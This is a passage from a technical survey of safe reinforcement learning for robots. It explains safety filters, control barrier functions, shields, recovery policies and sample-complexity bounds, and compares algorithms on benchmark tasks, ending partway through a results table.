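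However, the memory starts empty, so the agent has to enter a dangerous state before MICE can steer it away from similar ones. The method can therefore reduce harm during training but cannot prevent the first accident. It would help to fill the memory from existing recordings, as the researchers suggest for fields such as autonomous driving.

### What someone has to know in advance

No algorithm can reliably avoid the first accident without prior knowledge. Suppose a robot faces two identical doors, one of which opens onto a staircase. Any rule for choosing between them would send the robot down the stairs in some possible building. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls safe exploration "generally ill-posed" without prior knowledge. That knowledge might be a model of how the robot moves, a starting policy known to be safe, or an assumption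 that similar actions in similar states have similar results.

The designer also has to look beyond the next step. A robot travelling at 2 metres per second that can slow down by 2 metres per second every second needs 1 metre to stop. If it is heading for a wall half a metre away, no action can prevent a collision. The largest safe set consists of all the states from which some policy can avoid harm for ever, and an action is safe only if it is certain to keep the robot inside that set.

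### Changing an action to the nearest safe one

The most common mechanism for robots with continuous controls lets the policy propose any action *u* and replaces it, if necessary, with the closest action that satisfies a safety condition. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, write the problem as

$$\min_{\tilde u}\;\tfrac12\lVert\tilde u-u\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad s(x,\tilde u)\le0$$

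where *x* is the state and *s* is the safety condition. A safe proposal passes through unchanged.

A control barrier function is one way to write the condition. The designer chooses a function *h* that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, and limits how fast it may shrink:

$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h$$

Suppose a robot must not cross a line on the floor. Let *h* be its distance from the line and let the action *u* be its speed towards it, so that *h* shrinks at rate *u*. The condition becomes *u* ≤ α*h*. With α = 1 per second, a robot half a metre away may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second. A proposed speed of 2 metres per second is reduced to 0.5, while a proposed speed of 0.3 is unchanged. The permitted speed falls to zero as the robot nears the line, so it never crosses.

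This guarantee assumes that the model of the robot is correct, that the controller reacts continuously and that a permitted action always exists. If the floor slopes and the robot drifts towards the line at an extra 0.1 metres per second, a policy that keeps pushing forward will end up 0.1 metres over the line with α = 1. With α = 2 the overshoot is only 0.05 metres, but a large α needs fast reactions. With α = 20 and one decision every tenth of a second, a robot half a metre from the line could choose 10 metres per second and travel a metre before its next decision. If its brakes are weak, it may be unable to slow down as much as the condition requires.

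A safety layer makes the same kind of correction without a hand-written model of the danger. The original 2018 version approximates the cost as a linear function of the action, according to *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023). If it predicts that an action *u* will lead to a next cost of 0.8 + 0.5*u* and the limit is 1, it caps *u* at 0.4. If the prediction is inaccurate, the cap will be too.

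Solving an optimisation problem at every step can be too slow for a robot with many joints. *FAITH* (2026) instead trains a neural network to output the corrected action directly, with a penalty for breaking a learned safety condition and a smaller penalty for departing from the proposed action. Both the condition and the correction are approximations, so the guarantee holds only "up to learning errors".

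### Making every available action safe

Instead of correcting unsafe actions, a designer can redefine what the actions mean. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, start from a constraint *k*(*x*) ≤ 0 and add a variable μ that measures the remaining room:

$$k(x)+\mu=0,\qquad \mu\ge0$$

The combinations of *x* and μ that satisfy this equation form a surface called the constraint manifold. At each point, the ATACOM method computes the directions that run along the surface, and the policy's action selects a mixture of them. Extra terms cancel any drift that would carry the robot off the surface and pull it back if it has left.

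For the robot near the line, with μ as the distance, one simple version turns an action of size *u* into a speed of

$$\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\mu^2}}\,u$$

The same action of size 1 moves the robot at 0.71 metres per second when it is a metre from the line, at 0.10 when it is 10 centimetres away, and not at all on the line itself. The policy can explore at random because every action it can choose satisfies the constraint.

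ATACOM needs a model of the parts that the robot controls, constraints that vary smoothly, and enough control to respond at once to all the constraints that apply. Liu and colleagues prove that if an unmodelled disturbance has a known maximum size, the constraint violation is also bounded, much like the 0.1-metre overshoot on the sloping floor.

Their simulations show that the method also depends on knowing how obstacles move. A small robot with a hand-written policy had to reach a target among ten obstacles that moved in circles and could match its top speed. It succeeded in 90% of episodes when it knew the obstacles' exact velocities, 64% when it estimated them from noisy positions, and 34% when it treated the obstacles as stationary. Even with exact velocities, it sometimes failed because several obstacles closed in and left no safe action. The constraints covered the distance to each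 obstacle but not the risk of becoming trapped.

In a simulated air hockey task, ATACOM was tested with wrong values for a robot arm's top speed. When the value was too high, the method relied on movements the motors could not make, and violations increased. When it was too low, violations generally decreased, but the arm hit the puck more slowly. It is therefore safer for a designer who is unsure of a robot's limits to underestimate them. With the correct value, about 0.1% of episodes still included a violation, mainly because the controller produced only 50 actions per second and tracked them imperfectly.

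### Shields

A shield suits rules that a designer can state exactly and check on a simplified model with a finite number of states. Before training, a program finds every state from which the agent can obey the rule forever. During training, the shield blocks any action that could lead outside those states.

Suppose a warehouse robot must never run out of power away from its charger, and each move between squares uses one unit of charge. The robot is safe as long as its charge is at least its distance from the charger. At a distance of 3 with 5 units left, it may move one square further away, because it will then have 4 units for the 4 moves back. At a distance of 3 with only 4 units left, the shield blocks that move, although the robot wouldn't run out of power for several more steps.

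If the simplified model includes everything that can happen, the robot never breaks the rule, however bad its policy is. But if an old battery sometimes uses two units for one move, the shield will allow moves that leave the robot stranded. The robot must also always be able to keep the rule. Dividing a continuous world into a manageable number of states is hard, so robotics researchers more often use methods that work on the original continuous states.

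### Recovery policies

A recovery policy takes control when the agent gets close to danger. Wang and colleagues train theirs before the agent starts on its task. A random policy first explores, and a safety critic learns how likely each action is to lead to an unsafe state, with later danger discounted:

$$Q(s,a)=c+(1-c)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

The cost *c* is 1 in unsafe states and 0 otherwise. If γ is 0.9 and an accident is certain in five steps, *Q* is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The recovery policy learns to choose actions with a low *Q*. During training on the task, the agent takes its own action if that action's *Q* is at or below a set threshold. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses the action.

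This approach doesn't need a formula for the danger, but it doesn't guarantee safety. If the critic misses a hazard, the recovery policy takes over too late or not at all. The critic's estimates also assume that the agent will keep acting at random, so it may rate a state as dangerous even if a competent policy could easily leave it. The random exploration at the start is itself unsafe unless it takes place in a simulator.

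The task and recovery policies can also conflict. If an obstacle lies between a robot and its target, the task policy drives the robot forward, the recovery policy drives it back, and it can get stuck at the edge of the recovery zone, even after both policies have finished training. Wang and colleagues add a reward for choosing actions similar to the recovery policy's when danger is high, which teaches the task policy to get out of danger by itself. This significantly reduced violations in their navigation experiments.

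### Must a safety filter lower the final return?

Every mechanism that checks or changes a proposed action is a safety filter. A perfect filter always outputs an action that keeps the agent in the largest safe set, and never changes an action that would do so. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter doesn't limit what an agent can learn, although some researchers expect filters to do so.

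Any policy run through this filter is safe, so it can't earn a higher return than the best safe policy. The filter doesn't change the best safe policy, so the agent can still learn it. The highest return with the filter therefore equals the highest return of any safe policy. The proof also requires every episode to start in the safe set.

The researchers tested two approximate filters on a wheeled robot from Safety-Gymnasium, with five runs per method. In one task the robot had to reach a goal without touching pillars or crossing a boundary, and in the other it had to drive in a circle inside a square. Both filters used a fallback policy trained in a simulator. One filter used a learned critic to check whether the proposed action was safe. The other simulated the action followed by the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the robot could then come to a stop.

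The simulation-based filter had no violations in any run. The critic-based filter had some, though fewer than CPO or an ordinary off-policy algorithm whose episodes ended on a violation. On the goal task, both filtered agents matched the ordinary algorithm's return, and on the circle task the simulation-based filter gave a higher return than any other method.

These results support the theory, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The filter's simulator matched the test environment exactly, and this robot can always stop safely, unlike an aircraft. The count of zero violations also excludes any that occurred while the fallback policy was learning. Neither filter was guaranteed to meet the proof's definition of perfect, because a poor fallback policy makes the filter reject actions from which a better one could have recovered.

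### Expanding outwards from a safe start

Cautious exploration begins with a few options known to be safe and adds others as evidence accumulates. It usually assumes that the cost changes smoothly between nearby options. Suppose a robot's cost limit is 1 and the designer assumes that the cost changes by at most 1 per metre. If the robot measures a cost of 0.4 at some point, it can treat everywhere within 0.6 metres as safe, then measure at the edge of this area and expand again. But if the cost can change by up to 3 per metre, a point 0.6 metres away could have a cost of 2.2. SafeOpt, an early method of this type, uses a statistical model to put a confidence range on the safety of each untried option.

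Vignola and colleagues apply the idea to whole policies. Their method, SBSRL, starts from an approximate model of how the system moves and a bound on the model's error. It draws *M* versions of the dynamics that are consistent with this bound. In each episode, it picks the policy with the highest predicted return whose expected cost is low enough in every version:

$$J_c(\pi,f^m)\le d-\Delta\quad\text{for }m=1,\dots,M$$

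Here *f*ᵐ is one version of the dynamics, and Δ is a margin for the difference between the real system and the closest version. After each episode, the new data narrow the range of possible dynamics, and more policies pass the test. SBSRL also requires each policy to visit situations where the model's predictions are still uncertain. When no safe policy would yield enough new information, SBSRL stops exploring and returns the best safe policy it can find.

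SBSRL guarantees, with a chosen high probability, that every policy it runs has an expected cost within the limit. A single episode can still exceed the limit because the guarantee covers only the expected cost. The guarantee assumes that the true dynamics lie within the stated error bound and that at least one policy is safe for all dynamics within that bound. If the bound is too small, all the sampled versions of the dynamics can be wrong together. SBSRL may also miss the best policy because it finds only those it can reach through a continuous series of safe policies.

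The theory also asks for far more than is practical. The margin is

$$\Delta=\zeta\sqrt{n}\,\frac{T^2C_{\max}}{\sigma}$$

where ζ is the error of the closest version, *n* the number of state variables, *T* the number of steps, *C*_max the highest cost per step and σ the size of the random noise. With four variables, 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 and noise of 0.1, Δ is 200,000ζ. To give up only 5 units of the cost limit, one of the sampled versions would have to match the real dynamics to within 0.000025. Even before accounting for that precision, an error bound of 2 and a 5% chance of having no close version would require about 8,900 samples.

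In practice, Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough. On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, SBSRL stayed within the cost limit in every episode over five runs and came close to the best possible return. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit on both tasks.

A scaled-up version of the method also ran on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind a pile of tyres. It used an ensemble of neural networks, which the theory does not cover, and began with recordings of real driving. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions. Over three runs, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout, while a version that used only the average of the cost critics had higher costs.

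### How interventions distort learning

When a filter changes an action, the agent may wrongly credit the result to the action it proposed. Suppose the robot near the line proposes 2 metres per second and the filter reduces this to 0.5. If the agent records a speed of 2 with a good outcome, it learns that driving at 2 is fine. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore advises training the critic on the action the robot carried out.

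Oh and colleagues instead treat the filter as part of the environment, so the agent does not observe that its action was changed. This also works, because the critic then estimates the value of proposing an action, and proposing 2 is harmless while the filter is there. But the designer must keep the same filter after training, because without it the robot would drive at 2.

Learning can stall even with a permanent filter. Suppose the best speed is 0.3 and the reward is 1 − (*v* − 0.3)², where *v* is the actual speed. The last column subtracts the square of the filter's change to the action.

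| Proposed speed | Actual speed | Reward | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.96 | −1.29 |

Without the penalty, every proposal above 0.5 earns the same reward, so an agent that proposes 2 gets no signal to slow down. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. The penalty trains the agent to reduce its proposal to 0.5, and from there the ordinary reward leads it to 0.3. In the line example, ATACOM avoids this problem because different actions produce different speeds unless the robot is exactly on the line.

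Markgraf and colleagues compared two ways of training with a filter. The simpler one treats the filter as part of the environment. The other builds it into the policy and calculates how a change in the proposal would affect the corrected action. For any proposal above 0.5 that calculated effect is zero, even though this method seems more informative. With the simpler method, an imperfect critic may still show some slope there by accident.

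The researchers tested both arrangements on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, steering past obstacles and managing a building's energy use. Each result came from seven training runs. With an algorithm that learns a deterministic policy, the simpler arrangement clearly did better on three of the four tasks. After they added a penalty or a similar correction to both, the built-in filter did at least as well but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

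The two arrangements were mathematically identical for the tested algorithm when the policy was randomised. Penalties helped a lot on the two balancing tasks and slightly on energy management. But they slightly reduced the return on the obstacle task, where the best actions lie close to unsafe ones. The penalty weight needs tuning, but a bad choice harms only performance, because the filter still blocks unsafe actions.

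### Is safe exploration necessary if training happens in a simulator?

A simulated crash harms nobody, so a designer can let the agent crash any number of times during training and judge only the final policy. Liu and colleagues say the usual approach in robotics is to train a policy in simulation and then deploy it without further learning. This can work well, as it did for the four-legged robot Solo-12. On this view, designers would do better to work on the simulator than on safe exploration.

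A simulator is never quite right, and the remaining errors can matter a great deal. Liu and colleagues trained a robot arm with seven joints to shoot an air hockey puck into a goal. It scored in 87% of simulated attempts but only 12% of real ones. Small errors in the movement of the arm and puck sent shots off target, and uneven airflow made the real puck drift more on one side of the table.

The researchers then let the arm keep learning on the real table, with ATACOM enforcing 21 constraints on its joints and its distance from the table and its edges. A second robot put the puck back after each shot. They first collected 100 episodes and retrained the critic on them before changing the policy, because the values it had learned in simulation were badly wrong. After 500 episodes, the arm was still worse than when it started. After 3,000 episodes, which took about 24 hours, it scored in 71%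 of attempts, compared with 30% for a conventional planning program. Constraint violations during the tests stayed close to zero.

This result covers a single task, and with 100 test shots the 71% is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. Simulation was useful here, since learning from scratch on the real table would have taken more than 100 hours. A more accurate simulator might also have narrowed the gap, although Liu and colleagues point out that building one takes extensive engineering and isn't always feasible.

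Safe learning on the real robot was practical here because the safety constraints concerned only the arm, which the researchers could model well. Scoring also depended on the puck and the airflow, which were harder to model. If the danger comes from something that nobody can model well, such as a person who moves unpredictably, a safety filter relies on an inaccurate model, just as the simulator does.

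## How much extra data does safe training need?

The amount of extra data depends mainly on whether the designer can tolerate a small violation of the cost limit. In theory, an agent that is allowed to exceed the limit slightly needs about as much data as an agent with no limit, while one that is not allowed to exceed it at all can need thousands of times more.

### What the theory predicts

The sample complexity of a problem is the number of steps an algorithm must observe before it can reliably find a good policy. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked it out for CMDPs with a finite number of states and actions, using a simulator in which the algorithm can try any action in any state. Apart from constants and some logarithmic factors, the numbers are

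$$N_{\text{small violation}}=\frac{SA\log(1/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2},\qquad N_{\text{no violation}}=\frac{SA\log(1/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

*S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions, γ is the discount factor, and δ sets the accepted chance of failure. The reward and cost at each step lie between 0 and 1, so neither can add up to more than 1/(1 − γ). The policy's return may fall short of the best feasible return by ε, and in the first case its expected cost may also exceed the limit by ε. The last symbol, ζ, is the Slater constant, which measures how far below the limit *d* the safest policy can get:

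$$\zeta=d-\min_\pi J_c(\pi)$$

The first number matches the known minimum for problems without constraints. The second is larger, and Vaswani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better on the hardest problems.

The difference comes from the safety margin. The algorithm samples every action in every state *n* times, estimates the environment's probabilities and solves the CMDP with those estimates. The resulting error in a policy's estimated return or cost is roughly 1/√(*n*(1 − γ)³). For this error to fall below ε, *n* must be about 1/((1 − γ)³ε²). Multiplying this by the number of state-action pairs, *SA*, gives the first formula.

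If the designer allows no violation, the algorithm has to lower the limit by a margin Δ at least as large as its error. One way to meet the lower limit is to follow the safest policy in a fraction Δ/ζ of episodes, which loses at most that fraction of the maximum return. To keep the loss below ε, the margin can be at most ε(1 − γ)ζ. The algorithm therefore has to estimate cost to within ε(1 − γ)ζ instead of ε, and the data it needs grow with the square of the precision. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the maximum total cost is 100, and the formulas give:

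| Room below the limit, ζ | Precision needed | Data compared with allowing a small violation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100 times |
| 2.5 | 0.025 | 1,600 times |
| 1 | 0.01 | 10,000 times |

The usual limit of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 is about 2.5 after discounting. Since costs are never negative, ζ can't be more than 2.5, so the strict bound is at least 1,600 times the relaxed one. The strict bound grows to infinity as the limit approaches zero.

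This is a worst case, in which the safest policy earns almost nothing. In the two-route example, the safest policy always takes route B and still earns 6. Lowering the limit from 1 to 0.9 reduces the best return from 7 to 6.9, a loss of 0.1, whereas the general argument allows for a loss of up to 0.7. Strict safety needs much more data only if the return-cost frontier is steep near the limit.

A designer can also avoid the strict case by lowering the limit by ε and allowing violations of up to ε, provided some policy can meet the lower limit. The resulting policy meets the original limit, but its return is guaranteed to be close only to the best return possible under the lower limit.

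A physical robot can't start from an arbitrary state. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) prove corresponding bounds for an algorithm that learns from whole episodes of *H* steps. It needs about *SAH*³/ε² episodes if small violations are allowed and *SAH*⁵/(ε²ζ²) if they are not. The algorithm returns a random choice among all the policies it ran, and "no violation" means only that the expected cost of this mixture is within the limit. Some of the policies may have exceeded the limit during training.

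*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) finds the same dependence on ζ when averages per step replace discounted totals. For problems with several limits, *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) defines ζ as the most room any policy leaves below its tightest limit. For example, if one policy is 5 below the first limit and 1 below the second, and the only other policy is 2 below both, ζ is 2. Adding a strict limit can therefore lower ζ and increase the data needed for the whole problem.

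### Ways to save data or time

These bounds apply to small problems that an algorithm can solve almost exactly. Agents that use neural networks have no comparable guarantee, and researchers have tried four main ways to reduce the amount of data these agents need for training.

| Approach | What it saves | What it needs from the cost signal |
|---|---|---|
| Off-policy | Steps, by learning from old ones repeatedly | A cost critic that is accurate for the current policy |
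| Model-based | Steps, by practising in a learned model | Enough recorded harm for the model to predict costs |
| Offline | All new steps | Recordings that show harm as well as how to avoid it |
| Massively parallel | Computing time | A way to estimate an episode's cost from short fragments |

### Reusing old data

An off-policy algorithm stores its data in a memory and learns from each step many times. But the memory includes costs from older policies, so their average is not the current policy's cost. Many off-policy methods therefore compare the limit with the cost critic's prediction. As described earlier, cost critics tend to underestimate, which can make the Lagrange multiplier fall when it should rise. This happens, for example, if the true cost is 30, the limit is 25 and the critic predicts 20.

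*SGPC* uses the cost critic to guide the policy as well as to set the multiplier. For each remembered state, it takes the action *a* that the policy would choose and generates small random changes to it. It then picks the change Δ*a* that minimises

$$0.1\,\lVert\Delta a\rVert_1+\max\big(0,\;Q_c(s,a+\Delta a)-\hat g-d\big)$$

where *Q*_c is the critic's prediction of future cost and ‖Δ*a*‖₁ is the size of the change. The correction *ĝ* is the difference between the critic's average prediction and the average cost of recent episodes. It is a rough correction, because the two averages cover different states. Training moves the policy towards the chosen action, but the agent still carries out its own action in the environment, so this is not a safety filter.

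Unlike an ordinary multiplier, the weight on this guidance never falls. The guidance stops when the policy appears safe and resumes at full strength if the policy leaves the safe region.

The table shows return and cost for the version built on soft actor-critic (SAC), with a cost limit of 25 and five training runs per method. SAC-Lagrangian is the same algorithm without the guidance, and CPO and CUP are on-policy.

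| Task | Steps | SAC-SGPC | SAC-Lagrangian | CPO | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1 million | 2,886 / 7.0 | 1,331 / 22.1 | 2,369 / 35.2 | 2,164 / 51.5 |
| Walker2d | 1 million | 2,831 / 1.5 | 921 / 27.1 | 1,520 / 44.9 | 2,136 / 119.4 |
| Hopper | 1 million | 1,121 / 4.0 | 932 / 17.1 | 1,105 / 61.1 | 1,386 / 10.9 |
| Point Goal | 3 million | 25.6 / 12.6 | 20.6 / 21.3 | 7.1 / 19.4 | 9.9 / 18.5 |
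| Point Button | 3 million | 29.4 / 14.4 | 32.6 / 26.9 | 12.0 / 31.1 | 6.9 / 24.4 |

SGPC had a higher return than both on-policy methods on four of these tasks, and CUP was better on Hopper. The on-policy methods were still improving on several tasks when training stopped, so the table shows how each method performs with little data. In the experiments by Spoor and colleagues described earlier, a PID version of PPO reached a return of 3,332 on Ant at a cost of 18.6 after 35 million steps. SGPC came within 14% of that return after 1 million steps, although the two studies may differ in other ways.

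The Point Goal result is less reliable than it looks. The researchers tried five other settings for the number and size of the random changes, and in four of them SAC-SGPC's average return was about 19 or 20, with a standard deviation of about 10. A return near zero in one of every five runs would produce those figures. The version built on TD3, another off-policy algorithm, was more consistent, with average returns between 22.8 and 23.6 in every setting.

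### Exploring within the limit

Off-policy agents can also gather data with a different policy from the one they are training. The trained policy may then meet the cost limit while the exploring policy breaks it. ORAC, the method in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), uses optimistic estimates from its critics to shift each exploratory action towards high reward or low cost. It does not limit the cost incurred during exploration.

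*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) adds such a limit. Its method, COX-Q, shortens the shift when the critic predicts that the full shift would exceed the limit. For example, if the limit is 10, the predicted cost is 8 and the full shift would add 4, COX-Q makes half the shift. If the predicted cost is already above the limit, it looks for a direction that lowers cost without lowering reward. It also reduces the maximum shift when recent costs have been too high.

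Safe exploration depends on the cost critic, which can underestimate costs. To counter this, COX-Q trains several critics that each predict a range of possible costs, pools the predictions and discards the lowest. On tasks with a speed limit, this kept the cost of exploration near or below the cost limit for most of training. In navigation, where costs are rarer, discarding predictions could hold back learning, so the researchers averaged the worst predicted costs instead. The critic still underestimated costs early on, and the agent exceeded its cost limit in both training and testing until the estimates improved. The researchers concluded that when costs are sparse, this underestimation is a bigger obstacle than the exploration method.

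They also trained agents to drive in three simulated situations: overtaking, an intersection and a T-junction, the last two without traffic lights. Each agent trained for 512,000 steps per situation and then made 2,000 test drives. The table shows totals for the three situations. Unsafe events are collisions and driving off the road, excluding any in the first 5,120 steps.

| Method | Unsafe events in training | Collisions in 6,000 test drives | Test drives that ran out of time |
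|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with PID control | 14,179 | 709 | 0 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 5,290 | 282 | 2 |
| CAL | 3,958 | 245 | 19 |
| ORAC | 10,641 | 143 | 985 |
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 132 | 5 |

ORAC and COX-Q used the same kind of critic here, so comparing them isolates the effect of exploration. COX-Q had 57% fewer unsafe events in training than ORAC and almost eliminated timeouts. CAL, an off-policy method with a cautious cost critic, caused even less harm in training but crashed nearly twice as often as COX-Q in the tests. PPO, the only on-policy algorithm, had three times as many unsafe events as COX-Q and still learned the least.

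Each result comes from a single training run, and none of the agents came close to meeting the cost limit. The limit was 0.01 and each unsafe event added 10 to the cost, which allows about one event per 1,000 drives if discounting is ignored. COX-Q had 23 unsafe events per 1,000 drives. Three quarters of its collisions were in the overtaking task, where the simulator lets other cars change lanes instantly and without signalling.

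### Practising in a learned model

A model-based method learns to predict how the environment responds, then trains the policy on simulated experience. *SafeDreamer* (2023) first collects data with a random policy, then repeats three steps. It trains its model on the recorded observations, actions, rewards and costs. It then simulates the policy inside the model, starting from recorded states, and uses the results to update the policy, the reward and cost critics, and the Lagrange multiplier. Finally, it runs a real episode, choosing actions with either the trained policy or a planner, and adds the new data to its records.

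If such a method simulates 15 steps from each of 1,000 recorded states, the agent gets 15,000 steps of practice without risking real harm. However, the model can predict harm only if the recordings include examples of it. With few collisions in the data, the model may predict zero cost for driving a robot through an obstacle. Training will then favour that route because it appears to offer reward at no cost, and the model may not improve until the robot has a real collision. One remedy is to use several models and require the policy to be safe in all of them, as Vignola and colleagues do.

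Model-based methods once had a clear lead on some tasks. Moghimi and Ávila Pires report that on the Goal task with a wheeled robot, the best earlier model-based method that kept its cost within 25 had a return of 29.1, compared with 22.1 for the best model-free method. Their own model-free, off-policy agent later reached 33.3 at a cost of 11.0, and SAC-SGPC, also model-free, reached 31.8 at a cost of 13.0 after three million steps. These are final returns, so they don't show which approach needs fewer steps.

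### Learning from recordings alone

An offline agent causes no harm while learning because it never acts, but someone still had to collect the data. The recordings that Gelo and colleagues used included violations that occurred during collection. Xue and colleagues used recordings with almost no violations, which made it hard for the agent to learn what was dangerous.

*VLM-SAFE* (2025) combines offline and model-based learning for autonomous driving. It trains a model on a fixed set of recorded drives. The model then simulates the drives used to train the policy and estimates their safety. The simulated drives give the agent more practice but no new information about the real world.

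Recordings can't show the results of actions that nobody took. If every recorded forklift slowed to 1 metre per second at a blind corner, the data can't show whether 2 metres per second would be safe. A cautious method will keep to 1, and an incautious one may rely on its critic's untested estimate. The designer also can't measure the final policy's cost without running the policy. Offline data may therefore be most useful as a starting point. Vignola and colleagues, for example, suggest using recordings to build the initial model and find the safe starting policy that their method needs.

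### Running thousands of simulations at once

Modern graphics cards and similar chips can simulate thousands of robots in parallel, so the policy can be updated after each robot has taken only a few steps. But a limit on total cost applies to a whole episode. In the default set-up used by Lim and Yoo, 2,000 simulated robots each take 10 steps between updates, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. If all the robots start together, their episodes finish only once every 100 updates.

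The simplest solution is to keep using the total cost from the last completed episode, but that total is out of date and includes costs from up to 100 different policies. When Lim and Yoo trained CPO this way on the Point robot's Goal task, with a cost limit of 25, the average cost was 55.5.

Their solution is to stagger the starts. They divide the robots into 100 groups, with the first group at step 0 of its episode, the second at step 10, the third at step 20, and so on. Every update then has data from every part of an episode, all from the current policy. Without discounting, the estimated cost of a full episode is

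$$\hat J_c=\sum_{m=0}^{99}\big(\text{average cost of group } m \text{ over its 10 steps}\big)$$

If robots spend an average of 0.25 steps out of 10 in a hazard, the estimate is 25. Staggering alone reduced CPO's cost from 55.5 to 27.1, with almost no change in return.

One bias remains, because earlier policies determined where each robot was at the start of its 10 steps. A robot may be in a safe place only because an older, more cautious policy took it there. Lim and Yoo train a network to estimate this bias and add the estimate to the margin for sampling error described earlier. In their tests, the margin for sampling error produced most of the improvement in safety, and the correction for earlier policies had little effect on its own.

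The table shows CPO's return and cost on the same task, averaged over eight runs. Every run had 500 updates, so runs with more robots also used more data.

| Robots | Total steps | Without margins | With both margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 million | 14.6 / 27.1 | 7.6 / 13.9 |
| 8,000 | 40 million | 21.2 / 27.0 | 18.8 / 21.2 |
| 32,000 | 160 million | 23.8 / 25.1 | 23.4 / 23.1 |

The margins cut the return by almost half with 2,000 robots, but by less than 2% with 32,000. The number of robots matters more than the number of steps because steps by the same robot are not independent samples. With 80,000 steps per update and both margins, the return was 18.8 for 8,000 robots taking 10 steps each and 16.4 for 2,000 robots taking 40 steps each.

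Lim and Yoo also tried estimating the episode's cost with a critic instead of adding up the recorded costs, but this was less reliable. With 8,000 robots and both margins, the average cost was still 26.9, because the margins don't allow for the critic's own errors.

### Fewer steps or less computing time?

Massively parallel training generally reached a lower return than ordinary training after the same number of steps. But with 8,000 robots, it reached a similar return in substantially less time and kept to the limit better. It is therefore the better choice when saving computing time matters more than saving steps.

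The time saved per step by adding robots depends on the simulation. Increasing the number of robots from 2,000 to 8,000 quadrupled the number of steps. Training took 3.2 times as long for the Point robot, so each step took about 20% less time. For the wheeled robot, it took 3.9 times as long, a saving of only 3% per step.

Off-policy methods often need fewer environment steps but more computation. SGPC needs few steps, but each policy update evaluates 16 possible actions per stored state in walking tasks and 64 in navigation. CAL was designed to save steps by updating its networks many times per step, but Li, Kooij and Spaan limited CAL to one update per step because more would have made it too cautious on tasks with sparse costs.

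Computing time is usually the main concern when training in a simulator, but every step on a physical robot takes real time and can do harm. At 20 actions per second, one million steps take about 14 hours and 160 million take about three months.

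## Do comparisons of algorithms hold across tasks and constraint types?

Simulating thousands of robots at once also makes it practical to compare many methods on many tasks. Tomilin and colleagues used CRAX to train plain PPO and seven safe methods on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They ran every combination ten times for 500 million steps, with a cost limit of 25. The evaluation took two weeks on one graphics processor and would have taken close to a year in Safety-Gymnasium. No method was best in every case, and the ranking changed with the task, the training settings and the treatment of near misses.

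### Wins and safe results

Each method has 24 results, one for each task and level. A result is safe if the average cost is below 25, and a method wins when it has the highest return of all the safe results. The last two columns repeat the count using the published averages, with any cost up to 28 treated as safe. The penalty method subtracts the cost from the reward with a fixed weight of 1.

| Method | Wins | Safe results | Wins, up to 28 | Safe results, up to 28 |
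|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% | 1 | 100% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | 6 | 96% |
| PID control | 1 | 79% | 1 | 100% |
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 7 | 92% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% | 5 | 88% |
| Fixed penalty | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| Sauté RL | 1 | 25% | 1 | 25% |
| Plain PPO | 2 | 12% | 2 | 12% |

PPO-Lagrangian looks much safer than PID control under the strict rule, but all five of PID's failures had costs between 25.2 and 26.5. A designer could probably remove them by training with a slightly lower limit. Sauté RL's failures were more serious, with costs between 35 and 481.

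An algorithm can also lose a comparison despite a higher return because it exceeds the cost limit, even slightly. On the easiest Goal task, FOCOPS had a return of 37.2, but its cost of 25.1 was just over the limit, so PPO-Lagrangian won with a return of 34.3. On the hardest speed-limit task, CRPO had a return of 2,846, but its cost of 36.3 was over the limit, so PID control won with a return of 903.

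An algorithm can rank first on a task without having learned it. In the hardest version of Lift, a six-legged robot must walk without using certain feet. None of the methods that met the limit learned to do this, and P3O ranked first because its return of 0.1 was marginally higher than the others'. Plain PPO's return was 15.6.

The effect of harder tasks is clearest for the fixed penalty, which was safe on 88% of tasks at the first difficulty level, 38% at the second and 25% at the third, because its weight stayed at 1 while the tasks changed. PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts its weight, was safe on every task at the two harder levels, though often with a low return.

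### Which constraints suited which method

The tasks differ in both the robot and the kind of cost. This table shows the winner at each level under the strict rule.

| Task | What incurs a cost | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Touching obstacles or entering hazards | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS | P3O |
| Push | The same | FOCOPS | FOCOPS | FOCOPS |
| Circle | Leaving the arena or entering hazards | CRPO | CRPO | FOCOPS |
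| Reach | Moving a robot arm into a hazard | Sauté RL | CRPO | FOCOPS |
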